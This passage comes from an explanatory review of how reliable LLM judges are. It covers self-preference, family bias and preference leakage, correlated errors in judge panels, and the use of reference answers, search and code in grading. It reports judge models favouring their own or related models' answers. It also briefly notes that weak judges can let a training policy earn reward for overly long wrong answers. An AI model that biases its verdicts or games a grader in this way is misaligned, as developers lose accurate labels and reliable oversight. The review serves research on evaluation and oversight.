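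Some of the measured bias comes from the other judges. When a judge moves its own answer up one place, it pushes another model's answer down one. Even a neutral judge would then seem to favour itself, because the rest of the panel ranks its answers too low. If the judges push all their rivals down equally, this adds about 0.15 places to each judge's bias score, which is about half of Qwen3.8-27B's score but very little of GPT-5.6 Sol's.

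The bias was about the same, 1.26 places, when judges ranked answers to 100 of the questions without any scoring criteria. It was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62 places, in simulated conversations between a doctor and a patient. In both settings, longer answers tended to rank higher.

Ansari and colleagues had not completed their physician review, so their results don't show whether the model that wrote an answer or the other judges ranked it more accurately. GPT-5.6 Sol may overrate its own medical answers, or the other models may underrate them. In either case, a developer who used GPT-5.6 Sol to label these answers would get many more labels in its favour than a developer who used the other models.

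### Why do the studies disagree?

The medical study found self-preference in all eight judges, while the study of story elements found almost none in unlabelled selections. Both controlled for quality by comparing how different judges rated the same item, so that control is unlikely to explain the difference. A more likely reason is that the medical answers were written text and the selections were not. Judges may favour their own answers because of their wording, length, format or presentation of evidence. This fits both recognition and a preference for predictable text, since both depend on cues in the writing.

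The two studies also conflict on whether knowing the author affects a judge's bias. In one study, the words "your own selection" raised scores, but in the medical study, showing the models' names slightly reduced the bias, from 1.24 to 1.15 places. A judge may not connect a name such as "gpt-5.6-sol" with itself, and the reputation attached to a name could help or hurt any of the models. The judges in the medical study also saw all eight answers together, while those in the other study scored one selection at a time and so had less information besides the label.

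Claude's results differ most between studies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 strongly disfavoured its own answers on everyday prompts but overrated its own failed programs, and two newer Claude models favoured their own medical answers. The studies also used different standards of quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro alone decided which everyday answers were equally good, while software checked the programs and seven other judges provided the comparison in medicine. Claude Sonnet 4.5's negative score on everyday prompts is the most doubtful result, because it would be enough for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to both overrate Claude's answers to produce it.

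A self-preference score from one task may therefore not apply to another, and a judge that disfavours its own answers in one test may not do so in training data. But the better-controlled studies consistently find that the bias varies widely between judges and that strong models aren't necessarily neutral.

### Can developers reduce it?

Having judges reason before the verdict doesn't reliably reduce self-preference. Chen and colleagues found that long reasoning made judges less likely to choose their own wrong answers. But Roytburg and colleagues, who used the swap as a control, got inconsistent results, and self-preference in Qwen models seemed to rise. Pombal and colleagues found that more reasoning effort didn't reduce the bias on the simple instructions they tested.

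Yang and colleagues had more success when they made the judge choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The answer chosen on most criteria won. This reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5% in four strongly biased judges, and by 69.9% in LongCat-Flash-Chat. In Pombal and colleagues' tests, a majority vote of five judges from different developers also reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

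A simpler approach is to keep a judge from labelling any pair that contains its own answer. In a dataset with answers from many models, a developer can give those pairs to another judge and keep the original judge for the rest. This removes direct self-preference, whatever its cause, but it doesn't remove any preference for predictable text or for answers from related models.

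## Do judges favour models related to them?

Even if a judge never labels its own answers, it may favour answers from related models, because related models often write alike.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, define three ways in which a judge can be related to a model that generates training data:

- They are the same model.
- One inherits from the other, because developers fine-tuned it from the other or trained it on the other's outputs.
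- They belong to the same family, like GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, and typically share an architecture and much of their training data.

These relations can produce two biases. In family preference, a judge favours answers written by a related model. In preference leakage, it favours answers from a student, a model trained on data that the judge or a related model generated. The student can come from a different developer, so its name may not reveal the connection.

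### Preference leakage

Li and colleagues had three teacher models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3-70B, answer the same 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. They fine-tuned three copies of Mistral-7B, one on each teacher's answers, and did the same with Qwen2.5-14B. They started from versions of these student models without instruction training, because that training might already have exposed them to other models' answers. The students then answered 1,305 questions from two benchmarks, and the teachers judged their answers in pairs.

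The leakage score compares how often a student wins when its own teacher is the judge (W_own) with how often it wins when the other student's teacher is the judge (W_other):

lift = (W_own − W_mean) / W_mean, where W_mean = (W_own + W_other) / 2

The score is the average lift of the two students. Suppose GPT-4o's student beats Gemini's student 60% of the time when GPT-4o judges and 40% when Gemini judges. The mean is 50%, and 60% is 1.2 times that, so the lift is 20%. If there are no ties, Gemini's student has the same lift, so the score is also 20%. Both judges see the same answers, so a difference in quality alone can't produce this score, but the score doesn't show which judge is biased.

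| Teachers, also used as judges | Score with Mistral-7B students | Score with Qwen2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3-70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3-70B | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Only the pairs that include Gemini show much leakage. GPT-4o and Llama may judge so similarly that each favours the other's student about as much as its own. A score near zero therefore doesn't prove that either judge is neutral.

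To compare the three relations, Li and colleagues used Mistral students with GPT-4o and Gemini as the original sources of data or judgment:

| Relation between judge and data generator | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Generator trained on the judge's outputs | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family, similar version | 8.9% |
| Same family, older version | 2.8% |

In the second row, a student wrote the training answers for a new Mistral model, so the judge's influence weakened only a little over two rounds of training. The low score for older relatives may partly reflect noisier verdicts, since the judges were GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. All four rows also come from one pair of model families and one kind of student.

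Leakage was much weaker when the teachers supplied only preference labels. GPT-4o and Gemini chose between two answers to each prompt, and the students learned from these choices through direct preference optimization. Their leakage score was 5.2%, compared with 23.6% for students that imitated the teachers' answers. Leakage rose steadily with the share of a teacher's answers in the training data, with no clear safe threshold.

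The judges favoured their students' answers even though they could identify them no better than chance. A small classifier could tell the three students apart 82.4% of the time. In a separate test, rewriting answers to remove stylistic traits cut the bias score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing formatting cut it to 9.8%. Style and formatting seem to account for much of the bias, although the rewriting could also have changed the content slightly.

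Li and colleagues also tested ways to reduce this bias, using human-labelled pairs in which one answer came from a student of GPT-4. They measured the bias as the rate at which GPT-4 wrongly chose its student's answer minus the rate at which it wrongly rejected that answer. The difference was 17.8 points with an ordinary prompt and 15.6 with step-by-step reasoning. Adjusting the scores with a separate calibration set reduced it to 7.3.

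### Do judges favour answers from their own family?

Leakage involves student models, but a judge may also have to evaluate answers from other models in its own family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested four families of open-weight models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. One judge from each family compared answers from every pair of families on 194 prompts, in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments (194 prompts × 6 pairs × 2 orders × 4 judges). No judge evaluated its own answers.

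An obvious way to measure family preference is to compare a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others. This mostly measures which family writes better answers. The scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the families' estimated ability. Awuni and colleagues instead kept the answers fixed and compared how much support they received from different judges. Support is the average share of a comparison that an answer wins, with a split verdict counted as half:

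| Family that wrote the answers | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other judges | Difference, in points | Obvious measure, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 | 16.0 |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 | 5.6 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 | −0.4 |

The obvious measure makes Qwen look strongly biased and Yi neutral, although both favour their own model families equally. The average difference is 6.7 points, but the other judges' biases inflate this figure, as with the medical rankings. If all four biases are equally strong, the other three judges' biases account for a quarter of the difference, and each judge's own bias is about 5 points.

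Differences in quality don't seem to explain the rest. Two human annotators agreed on the better answer, or on a tie, in 266 of 400 pairs. For the 248 of these with complete judge data, adding the human verdict to the statistical model barely changed the family effect. The annotators agreed only moderately (kappa 0.48), so this result doesn't rule out small differences in quality.

Judges may favour answers from their own family partly because those answers are more predictable to them. Answers from the judge's own family had a perplexity of about 2 for the judge, compared with about 4 for other answers (lower perplexity means more predictable). Including predictability in the statistical model reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. This doesn't prove that predictability causes the preference, because shared training could make an answer both more predictable and more attractive for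 another reason.

Position bias may hide some of the effect. Swapping the order of the answers changed 55.4% of verdicts, and these pairs counted as ties. Among pairs with consistent verdicts, the family effect was 21.1 points. That figure comes from a selected set of pairs and gives more weight to the more consistent judges, so it isn't a better estimate. Awuni and colleagues also compared a balanced panel with panels in which one judge shared a family with one of the candidates. Changing the judges altered 18.5% of the outcomes.

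Proprietary models also show family preference. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) had people score 5,364 answers from nine models, then compared the judges' scores for answers that people had scored equally. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave higher scores to their own answers and to those of related models. Pombal and colleagues also found family preference when judges used rubrics.

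*Corporate Loyalty* (2026) tested whether judges were partial to their own developers when they assessed answers about AI companies' controversies. It found no significant partiality for any of seven developers. This result is compatible with the preference for the way a developer's models write, which is different from partiality to the developer as a subject.

### Judges that learn from a teacher

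Many small open models used as judges learned to evaluate from GPT-4's verdicts and written explanations. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* that these judges can also learn GPT-4's preference for its own answers. A developer who uses one of them instead of GPT-4 may therefore not avoid this bias.

Researchers trained copies of Mistral-7B as judges on two evaluation datasets labelled by GPT-4. In MT-Bench pairs with one GPT-4 answer, people preferred that answer 62.8% of the time, while the trained judges chose it about 75% of the time. Some of this gap may come from ties, because the human figure counts a tie as not preferring GPT-4's answer, whereas the judges had to pick a winner.

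A second test gives clearer evidence. Each pair contained a deliberately flawed GPT-4 answer and a better answer from another model. Liu and colleagues compared judges that had learned from GPT-4 with judges that had learned from GPT-3.5:

| Training dataset | Accuracy after learning from GPT-3.5 | Accuracy after learning from GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| AutoJ-pairwise | 26.9% | 18.2% |
| Preference Collection | 31.4% | 25.3% |

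All four judges did far worse than chance, so most of their errors can't be due to learning from GPT-4 in particular. The flawed answers were designed to be appealing. The additional loss of 6 to 9 points is better evidence of teacher preference bias, especially because learning from GPT-4 improved accuracy on two ordinary benchmarks. GPT-3.5 is related to GPT-4, so this comparison could understate the bias.

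The loss remained when the researchers kept only training examples on which both teachers had chosen the same winner. The labels were identical in those examples, so some of the bias must have come from GPT-4's written explanations. Liu and colleagues propose using a third model to remove doubtful labels and rewrite the explanations to focus on serious flaws. Where a judge's training data came from can therefore matter as much to a developer as which model the judge is.

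### Why isn't a panel of judges enough?

A panel can reduce a bias that only one member has, but it can't outvote a mistake that most members share. Suppose three judges each err on 20% of pairs. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when exactly two or all three err:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104, or 10.4%

If the judges always make the same errors, the majority is wrong 20% of the time, and the second and third judges add nothing.

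Real panels fall between these cases. The error correlation, ρ, is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. As a simple illustration, suppose the judges give identical verdicts on a share ρ of pairs and judge independently on the rest. With ρ = 0.56, the majority errs on 0.56 × 20% + 0.44 × 10.4% ≈ 15.8% of pairs, so more than half of the benefit of voting is lost.

Researchers often convert the average correlation into an effective number of judges:

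effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 count as 3 / 2.12 ≈ 1.4 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.4, a panel of any size counts as at most 1 / 0.4 = 2.5. The formula describes how much the average of the votes varies, so it doesn't predict how often the majority is right.

### How often do models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so this doesn't by itself show that the models learned the mistake from the same data. Sharing a developer added only about 2 percentage points to this rate. In a larger set of 349 models, it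 added about 7 points, and sharing a base architecture added about 8. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different developers.

Shared mistakes can bias a judge towards related models, independently of style. If a judge works out its own answer and gets it wrong, it will mark the same wrong answer from another model as correct. Kim and colleagues simulated this by using one model's answers as the key for grading others. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own developer.

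Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar pattern when judges assessed free-text answers. They measured similarity with a variant of Cohen's kappa that defines chance agreement as the agreement expected of two independent models with the same accuracies. Nine judges marked answers from 39 models as right or wrong without a reference answer. All nine gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after a correction for accuracy, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.65. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct, but only 67% of Llama 3.1-70B's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama 3.1-70B scored 51%.

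Goel and colleagues also found that errors across 130 models became more alike as capability increased, even between models from different developers. They didn't establish the cause of this correlation. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) lists two possible causes of agreement besides independent reasoning: both models may have seen the benchmark in training, or they may have inherited the same behaviours.

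### How much do judges from different developers help?

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven model families. On 1,000 preference pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark with known preferred answers, their errors were so similar that they were equivalent to 2.0 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 92.7% of the time, while the best single judge was right 95.5% of the time. Adding the weaker judges didn't help, though a developer would need trusted labels to identify the best judge.

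Kohli also asked the judges whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither, and used the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The nine judges agreed unanimously on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those. Independent judges with the same accuracy would be wrong on about 0.02%. Some items may have more than one defensible reading, but the judges' agreement was much weaker evidence than nine independent votes would have been.

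On this task, the average error correlation was about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 between families. Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the effective number from 2.2 to 1.9. Asking the judges to reason step by step also reduced it to 1.9, because their errors became more alike.

A test with newer models gave a similar result. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared several panels on 400 RewardBench pairs:

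| Panel | Average accuracy of one judge | Error correlation | Effective number of judges | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| These six frontier models and five open-weight models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

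The three judges from different developers made more similar errors than the three Gemini models did. Across all six frontier models, the average correlation between errors was 0.42 for models from different developers and 0.40 among the Gemini models, so changing developers had almost no effect on the correlation.

Wrong reference labels could explain part of the high correlation. Suppose 3% of the labels are wrong and accurate judges make independent mistakes on 5% of pairs. The judges would usually all be marked wrong on the mislabelled pairs, which alone would produce a correlation of about 0.33. Hossain and colleagues found that adding label errors hardly changed their estimate for ten open-weight judges. But those judges were much less accurate, so wrong labels accounted for a smaller share of their apparent errors.

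Combining strong and weak models gave more varied errors, with an average correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of a frontier judge and those of an open-weight one. This didn't always improve the labels, and the mixed panel was slightly less accurate than the three leading models on RewardBench. On 300 pairs about safety, where the leading models were less accurate, the mixed panel labelled 71.3% correctly against their 68.0%, a difference of only 10 pairs.

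Another option is to have a second model check the first judge's reasoning. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Chain-of-Models* on factual questions with misleading cues. When a cue claimed that experts favoured a wrong answer, Qwen2.5-72B was right 66.5% of the time alone and 82.8% of the time after GPT-4o checked its work. When the user suggested a wrong answer, checking by GPT-4o lowered accuracy from 65.5% to 64.0%, while checking by Zhipu AI's GLM-5 raised it to 89.0%.

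A model that resists a cue by itself may still be poor at checking another model's reasoning. When Kimi K2.5 faced the claim about experts, it was right 82.0% of the time without Qwen's reasoning and 50.0% of the time with it. A developer who wants a second opinion should test the two models together on questions with known answers, because the second may fail to correct the first even if it comes from a different company and scores well by itself.

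## Can a judge tell whether an answer is true?

Developers who want truthful answers often ask the judge to rate truthfulness directly. A recent example comes from Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, a system that picks which pairs of answers to label. Their judge, the open-weight model Qwen3-235B, reads the user's prompt and one response, and looks for three kinds of hallucination:

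- statements that conflict with established knowledge
- statements that depart from the instructions or from text the user supplied
- statements that contradict each other

It then gives a score from 1 (entirely unreliable) to 5 (no hallucination). Melikidze and colleagues took this prompt from UltraFeedback.

A careful reader can find the second and third kinds of error from the text alone. To find the first kind, the judge must already know the fact, because the prompt includes no reference answer or source and the judge can't look anything up. In the PRISM example, the judge could mark "Jacob Zuma" as false only if its training data had covered his successor.

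The prompt also forbids written reasoning. The judge outputs a single digit, and the score is the average of the five possible digits, weighted by their probabilities. When Melikidze and colleagues let the judge reason first, it gave the preferred answer the higher score in 73.5% of pairs instead of 76.7%, and labelling took about 15 times as long. Ties partly explain the lower figure. After reasoning, the judge put so much probability on one digit that 11.3% of pairs tied, and breaking those ties at random would have raised the figure to about 79%. This test also measures agreement with preferences, and reasoning matters much more when the task is to find the correct answer.

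### Does a judge need to know the answer?

A judge without a reference answer should grade well only where it knows the facts. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested this in *No Free Labels* on 200 questions with definite answers. Financial professionals wrote 160 of them with full worked solutions, spending about an hour on each question. One is about how a two-year lease of telephones affects a company's accounts under an international accounting standard. The other 40 came from the maths and reasoning parts of MT-Bench.

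Six models answered every question, which gave 1,200 responses. Three annotators, who could see the worked solution, graded each response and marked it incorrect if it contained any mistake. Krumdick and colleagues dropped the 14% of responses on which the annotators reached no clear verdict.

Five of the six models then acted as judges. In the pairwise test, each pair had one correct and one incorrect response, and a judge that changed its verdict when the order changed got a tie. The annotators had graded the judges' own answers too, so the researchers could separate the questions a judge had answered correctly from those it had got wrong. Each judge worked with no reference, with its own answer as the reference, and with the human solution. The table gives Cohen's kappa with the annotators:

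| Judge | Own answer to the question | No reference | Own answer as reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Correct | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | Incorrect | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | Correct | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | Incorrect | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | Correct | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi-4 | Incorrect | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Correct | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
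| Qwen2.5-7B | Incorrect | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | Correct | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | Incorrect | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

If the correct response comes first in half of the pairs and the judge never ties, kappa equals 2 × accuracy − 1. GPT-4o's kappa of 0.78 then corresponds to picking the correct response 89% of the time, and its kappa of 0.30 corresponds to 65%. Guessing would give 50%. The real accuracies differ a little because of ties.

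GPT-4o did even worse with its own wrong answer as the reference, at 0.16, or about 58%. A wrong reference makes correct responses look wrong and responses with the same mistake look correct.

Most of the difficulty in grading the questions a model gets wrong came from not knowing the answer, since with a human reference GPT-4o scored 0.83 on these questions and Llama scored 0.92. Both scores may be somewhat too high, because the annotators graded with the same references. The rest of the difficulty may be because these questions are harder, which might make them harder for anyone to grade.

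The pattern was similar when judges graded one response at a time. GPT-4o's kappa on questions it couldn't answer was 0.16 without a reference and 0.81 with a human reference. A correct reference can also make up for a weaker judge. Qwen2.5-7B with human references often graded better than GPT-4o without them.

The judges in this study date from 2024, but another study also found a link between answering and grading. Chen, Wei and colleagues found in their work on self-preference that models that solved more problems were better judges.

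### Does a person have to write the reference?

GPT-4 wrote the reference answers that come with MT-Bench's maths and reasoning questions. Krumdick and colleagues checked all 40 and found faults in 15. Some gave a wrong final answer, and others reached the right answer by invalid reasoning. Developers who used these references without checking them gave their judges a faulty standard for more than a third of these questions.

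To find out whether a reference has to come from a person, the researchers took GPT-4o answers that the annotators had marked as correct and used them as references for all five judges:

| Reference | Kappa on all questions in this test | Kappa where the judge's own answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o's answer, verified by people | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| Written by people | 0.69 | 0.57 |
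| Deliberately wrong | 0.21 | 0.24 |

Overall, the verified references gave about two-thirds of the improvement that human references did, and most of that improvement where the judges needed help. Checking an answer can therefore replace much of the work of writing one. However, this test could only include questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly. If no available model can produce a correct answer, a person has to work out the answer.

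### Why doesn't overall agreement reveal the problem?

An overall figure mixes the questions a judge can answer with those it can't. With GPT-4o's approximate accuracies, it would be

accuracy = 0.89 × share of questions it can answer + 0.65 × share it can't

If the judge can answer 90% of the questions, its overall accuracy is 86.6%. A developer who sees only this number has no reason to suspect that the judge mislabels about a third of the pairs whose questions it cannot answer.

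The mix is likely to be worse in training. A question that the policy always answers correctly never produces a pair with one true and one false answer. Such pairs come from questions that the policy sometimes gets wrong, and a judge of similar ability will get many of these wrong too. If it can answer only half of them, its accuracy falls to 77%. Models also tend to make the same mistakes, as Kim and colleagues found, so the false answer may be the one the judge would have given.

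Overall agreement can also make good and bad judges look alike. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges in March and April 2026 on MT-Bench and on JudgeBench. JudgeBench contains 350 pairs of answers about general knowledge, logic, mathematics and code, and each pair has an objectively correct winner. These are the results for six of the judges:

| Judge | Agreement with people on MT-Bench | Correct verdicts on JudgeBench |
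|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 96.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 95.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.2% | 83.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 81.2% |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 66.7% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 84.1% | 66.4% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Llama 3.3-70B differ by less than a point on MT-Bench, which measures agreement with people, but by 30 points on JudgeBench, where correctness decides the winner. A developer who chose between them by agreement with people might well take Llama because it is cheaper, even though it picks the wrong answer in a third of the JudgeBench pairs.

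### Do stronger judges solve the problem?

One objection to *No Free Labels* is that its judges are old and newer models can answer many more questions. Results on JudgeBench support this. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, November 2026) measured an accuracy of 94.7% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 93.1% for GPT-5.6, both with reasoning. GPT-4o gets a third of the pairs wrong, so the best judges now make far fewer mistakes on this kind of question.

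The gain depends on reasoning as well as on the model. Without reasoning, GPT-5.6 scored 84.4%, and the cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 70.1%, not much better than GPT-4o. Reasoning raised the accuracy of the very small Qwen3.5-4B from 65.6% to 84.0%. Developers who label hundreds of thousands of pairs have a strong incentive to use small judges and turn reasoning off, as Melikidze and colleagues did. Labels produced this way won't be as accurate as the leading models' judgments on JudgeBench.

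Subramanian found a cheaper way to get most of this accuracy. GPT-5.6 wrote one short reference answer per prompt, and a "decision model" checked whether each response agreed with it. Decision models return a probability for each of a few fixed options instead of writing text, so they cost little to run. With the reference, 11 of the 14 decision models scored 90–93% on JudgeBench. In a separate task, which was to find a correct answer among 16, a decision model called Jev did about as well with a reference as GPT-5.6 did with reasoning, and it cost about half a cent per prompt instead of eight cents.

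Nobody verified these references, but the method still worked, presumably because GPT-5.6 can solve most JudgeBench questions. On harder questions, the method would be riskier than grading each answer separately, because one wrong reference would affect the labels of all 16 answers in the same direction.

JudgeBench scores may also overstate how well judges do on other material. The questions come from existing datasets, so newer models may have seen some of them in training. The wrong answers weren't written to persuade, and strong judges do much worse on JudgeBench-Pro, the version from *BiasScope* with more appealing wrong answers.

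Newer judges therefore avoid much of the earlier failure on questions they can now solve. But benchmark questions stay fixed, while training prompts get harder as policies improve. A judge that can answer 95% of today's questions may answer only half of the next set, and these results give no evidence that it would grade those as accurately.

### What if the answer depends on something the judge can't see?

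Some errors don't depend on ability. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) gave three judges claims from the LLM-AggreFact benchmark, in which each claim is supposed to follow from a source text. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bad claims a judge flags and the share of good claims it accepts, so guessing gives 0.5.

The three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source, and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Access to the source made far more difference than the choice of judge, even though the judges' prices differed by a factor of 10 or more. This test measures faithfulness to a text, and a claim can be true without following from its source. But the same limit applies to questions about a user's own documents or about events after the judge's training, because more reasoning can't supply a fact that is in neither the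 prompt nor the model.

On another task, a judge given only the most relevant 11% of the source still found 98% of the errors it could find with the full text. Choosing the right text matters more than supplying all of it, since a plausible but wrong document of the same length raised false complaints from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer.

Even the right kind of source may be incomplete. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), a small study of an assistant that answers students' questions about university policy, GPT-5.4 was given the retrieved policy text and scored answers from 0 to 2. It agreed reasonably well with people on whether an answer followed from the text (kappa 0.40), but barely on whether the answer was correct (kappa 0.14). It also scored correctness higher than people did, averaging 1.44 against their 1.24. One possible reason is that the retrieved text sometimes left out the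 relevant rule, so the judge couldn't check answers against it.

### Do judges follow the reference?

A reference answer helps only if the judge uses it, and on short factual questions judges usually do. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a judge with the correct answer agreed with a human annotator 98–100% of the time, depending on the type of question. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) found one error in 30 verdicts by Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge had used its own knowledge instead of the reference, but the question was ambiguous enough that its verdict was defensible.

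In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) studied when judges override a reference answer. They took questions with known answers, replaced the correct reference with a wrong one, and told 13 judges to grade by the reference provided. A judge that followed this instruction would accept the wrong answer and reject the correct one.

GPT-4o often failed to follow the reference answer when that answer was wrong. On science questions with a randomly chosen wrong reference, its accuracy at following the reference fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, mainly because it rejected answers that matched the reference. When the wrong reference was plausible, its accuracy fell only to 77.1%. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points in any of the main tests. Reasoning reduced Qwen3-30B's loss on the science questions from 49.3 points to 13.8. Detailed instructions and worked examples did not solve the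 problem.

Whether overriding the reference is a fault depends on what the label is for. If the reference is wrong and the judge's own answer is right, overriding it produces a more truthful label, and Krumdick and colleagues saw a few cases of this. But the judge may also override a correct reference because its own information is mistaken or outdated, for example when someone new has taken office since the judge was trained.

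Lee and colleagues selected questions on which the judge's own answer disagreed with the original reference. The judge graded about equally well with that reference and with one that matched its own answer. Judges therefore seem to follow a correct reference fairly readily when their own answer was wrong, perhaps because they are less confident in those answers. They depart from the reference most when it contradicts something widely known. A developer whose references include recent changes to well-known facts should test whether the judge follows them, especially if the judge is an older model.

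Weak judges can also misread a response even when the reference answer is correct. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that less capable judges may accept excessively long wrong answers, which gives a model in training a way to earn rewards for them.

### What if the reference is incomplete?

A list of reference answers can leave out other correct answers. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, studied this with EVOUNA, a collection of model answers to factual questions. The dataset labels an answer incorrect when it doesn't agree with the references. The researchers estimated that about 30% of the answers labeled incorrect were correct, while about 4% of those labeled correct were wrong.

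Judges that relied on the references repeated these mistakes. Feng and colleagues collected 26 answers that their annotators found correct but the dataset marked incorrect. On a scale from 0 to 1, judges that saw only the references gave these answers average scores of 0.29 to 0.34. Judges that also saw retrieved facts gave them 0.65 to 0.78.

In 624 development answers, a judge using references wrongly rejected 66 answers and wrongly accepted 5. A match with the reference is therefore good evidence that an answer is correct, but a mismatch is much weaker evidence that it is wrong.

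A reference answer can make the judge worse on open-ended tasks, where many different answers are good. When Kumar and colleagues gave a judge a correct reference summary along with the news article, the judge lost 82% of the precision it had gained from seeing the article. The reference alone was no better than giving the judge neither text. Subramanian found a similar effect on RewardBench 2, where the judge picks the best of four answers and correctness is only one of several criteria. There, GPT-5.6's references lowered the accuracy of the best decision model from 87.0% to 81.8%. References suit questions with one definite answer, and the judge needs the source or clear criteria for the rest.

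### Can search and code fill the gaps?

A judge that can search doesn't depend on what it remembers or on what the reference's writer thought of. Feng and colleagues built a grader called FactForm, which works in this order:

1. A model writes up to three Wikipedia queries from the question alone and turns the results into a short factual note.
2. The judge accepts an answer that matches a reference.
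3. If the answer doesn't match, the judge normally checks it against the note.
4. If the note doesn't settle a different answer, the judge falls back on its own knowledge and gives a less certain score.

The grader also lowers the score of any answer with a material error, even if the answer matches a reference. The search doesn't use the answer being graded, so a confident false claim can't skew the results towards pages that seem to support it.

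Feng and colleagues compared FactForm with a judge that used only references and gave a yes-or-no verdict. Both ran on the same model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and people checked 400 of the answers against the facts:

| Grader | Average score for wrong answers (ideal: 0) | Average score lost on correct answers (ideal: 0) | Average of the two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| References only | 0.027 | 0.198 | 0.112 |
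| FactForm | 0.073 | 0.082 | 0.077 |

FactForm rejected far fewer correct answers but accepted more wrong ones. This may not be an improvement for training, because if most of a policy's answers are wrong, the extra wrong answers it accepts could outnumber the extra correct ones.

Searching the web takes time and costs money, so the judge in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) first grades from memory and searches only if its uncertainty is above a threshold. It then grades again. If it is still too uncertain, it gives no verdict and marks the case for human review.

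The method sets its thresholds using questions with known answers. Suppose a developer will tolerate errors in up to 20% of the accepted verdicts. On the test questions, one setting accepts 200 verdicts, of which 30 (15%) are wrong. That rate could be low by luck, so the method computes an upper limit that the true error rate should stay below with 95% confidence. The limit is just under 20%, so the setting passes. Among the settings that pass, the method chooses the one that accepts the most verdicts.

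Badshah and colleagues report that search let the judges give many more verdicts at the same error rate. Working from memory, their largest judge, Qwen3-14B, could grade only about 45% of answers on one set of trivia questions, even when allowed a 20% error rate. The judges had 4 to 14 billion parameters, so the results provide little evidence about the strongest judges.

The error limit applies only to the average accepted verdict, so the judge can be much less reliable on a difficult subset. It also assumes that new questions resemble the test questions. A policy's answers change during training, so a limit measured at the start may not hold later. Badshah and colleagues decided which test answers were correct by comparing them with references, which can be incomplete. Trying many thresholds raises the chance that one passes by luck, but they also report a stricter version that corrects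 for this.

Code execution helps with other questions. A judge can run a program instead of predicting its output, and it can check a long calculation without relying on its own arithmetic. But a passed test only shows that the program works on the inputs in that test, so incomplete tests make a judge accept wrong programs. Incomplete references cause the opposite error, making a judge reject correct answers.

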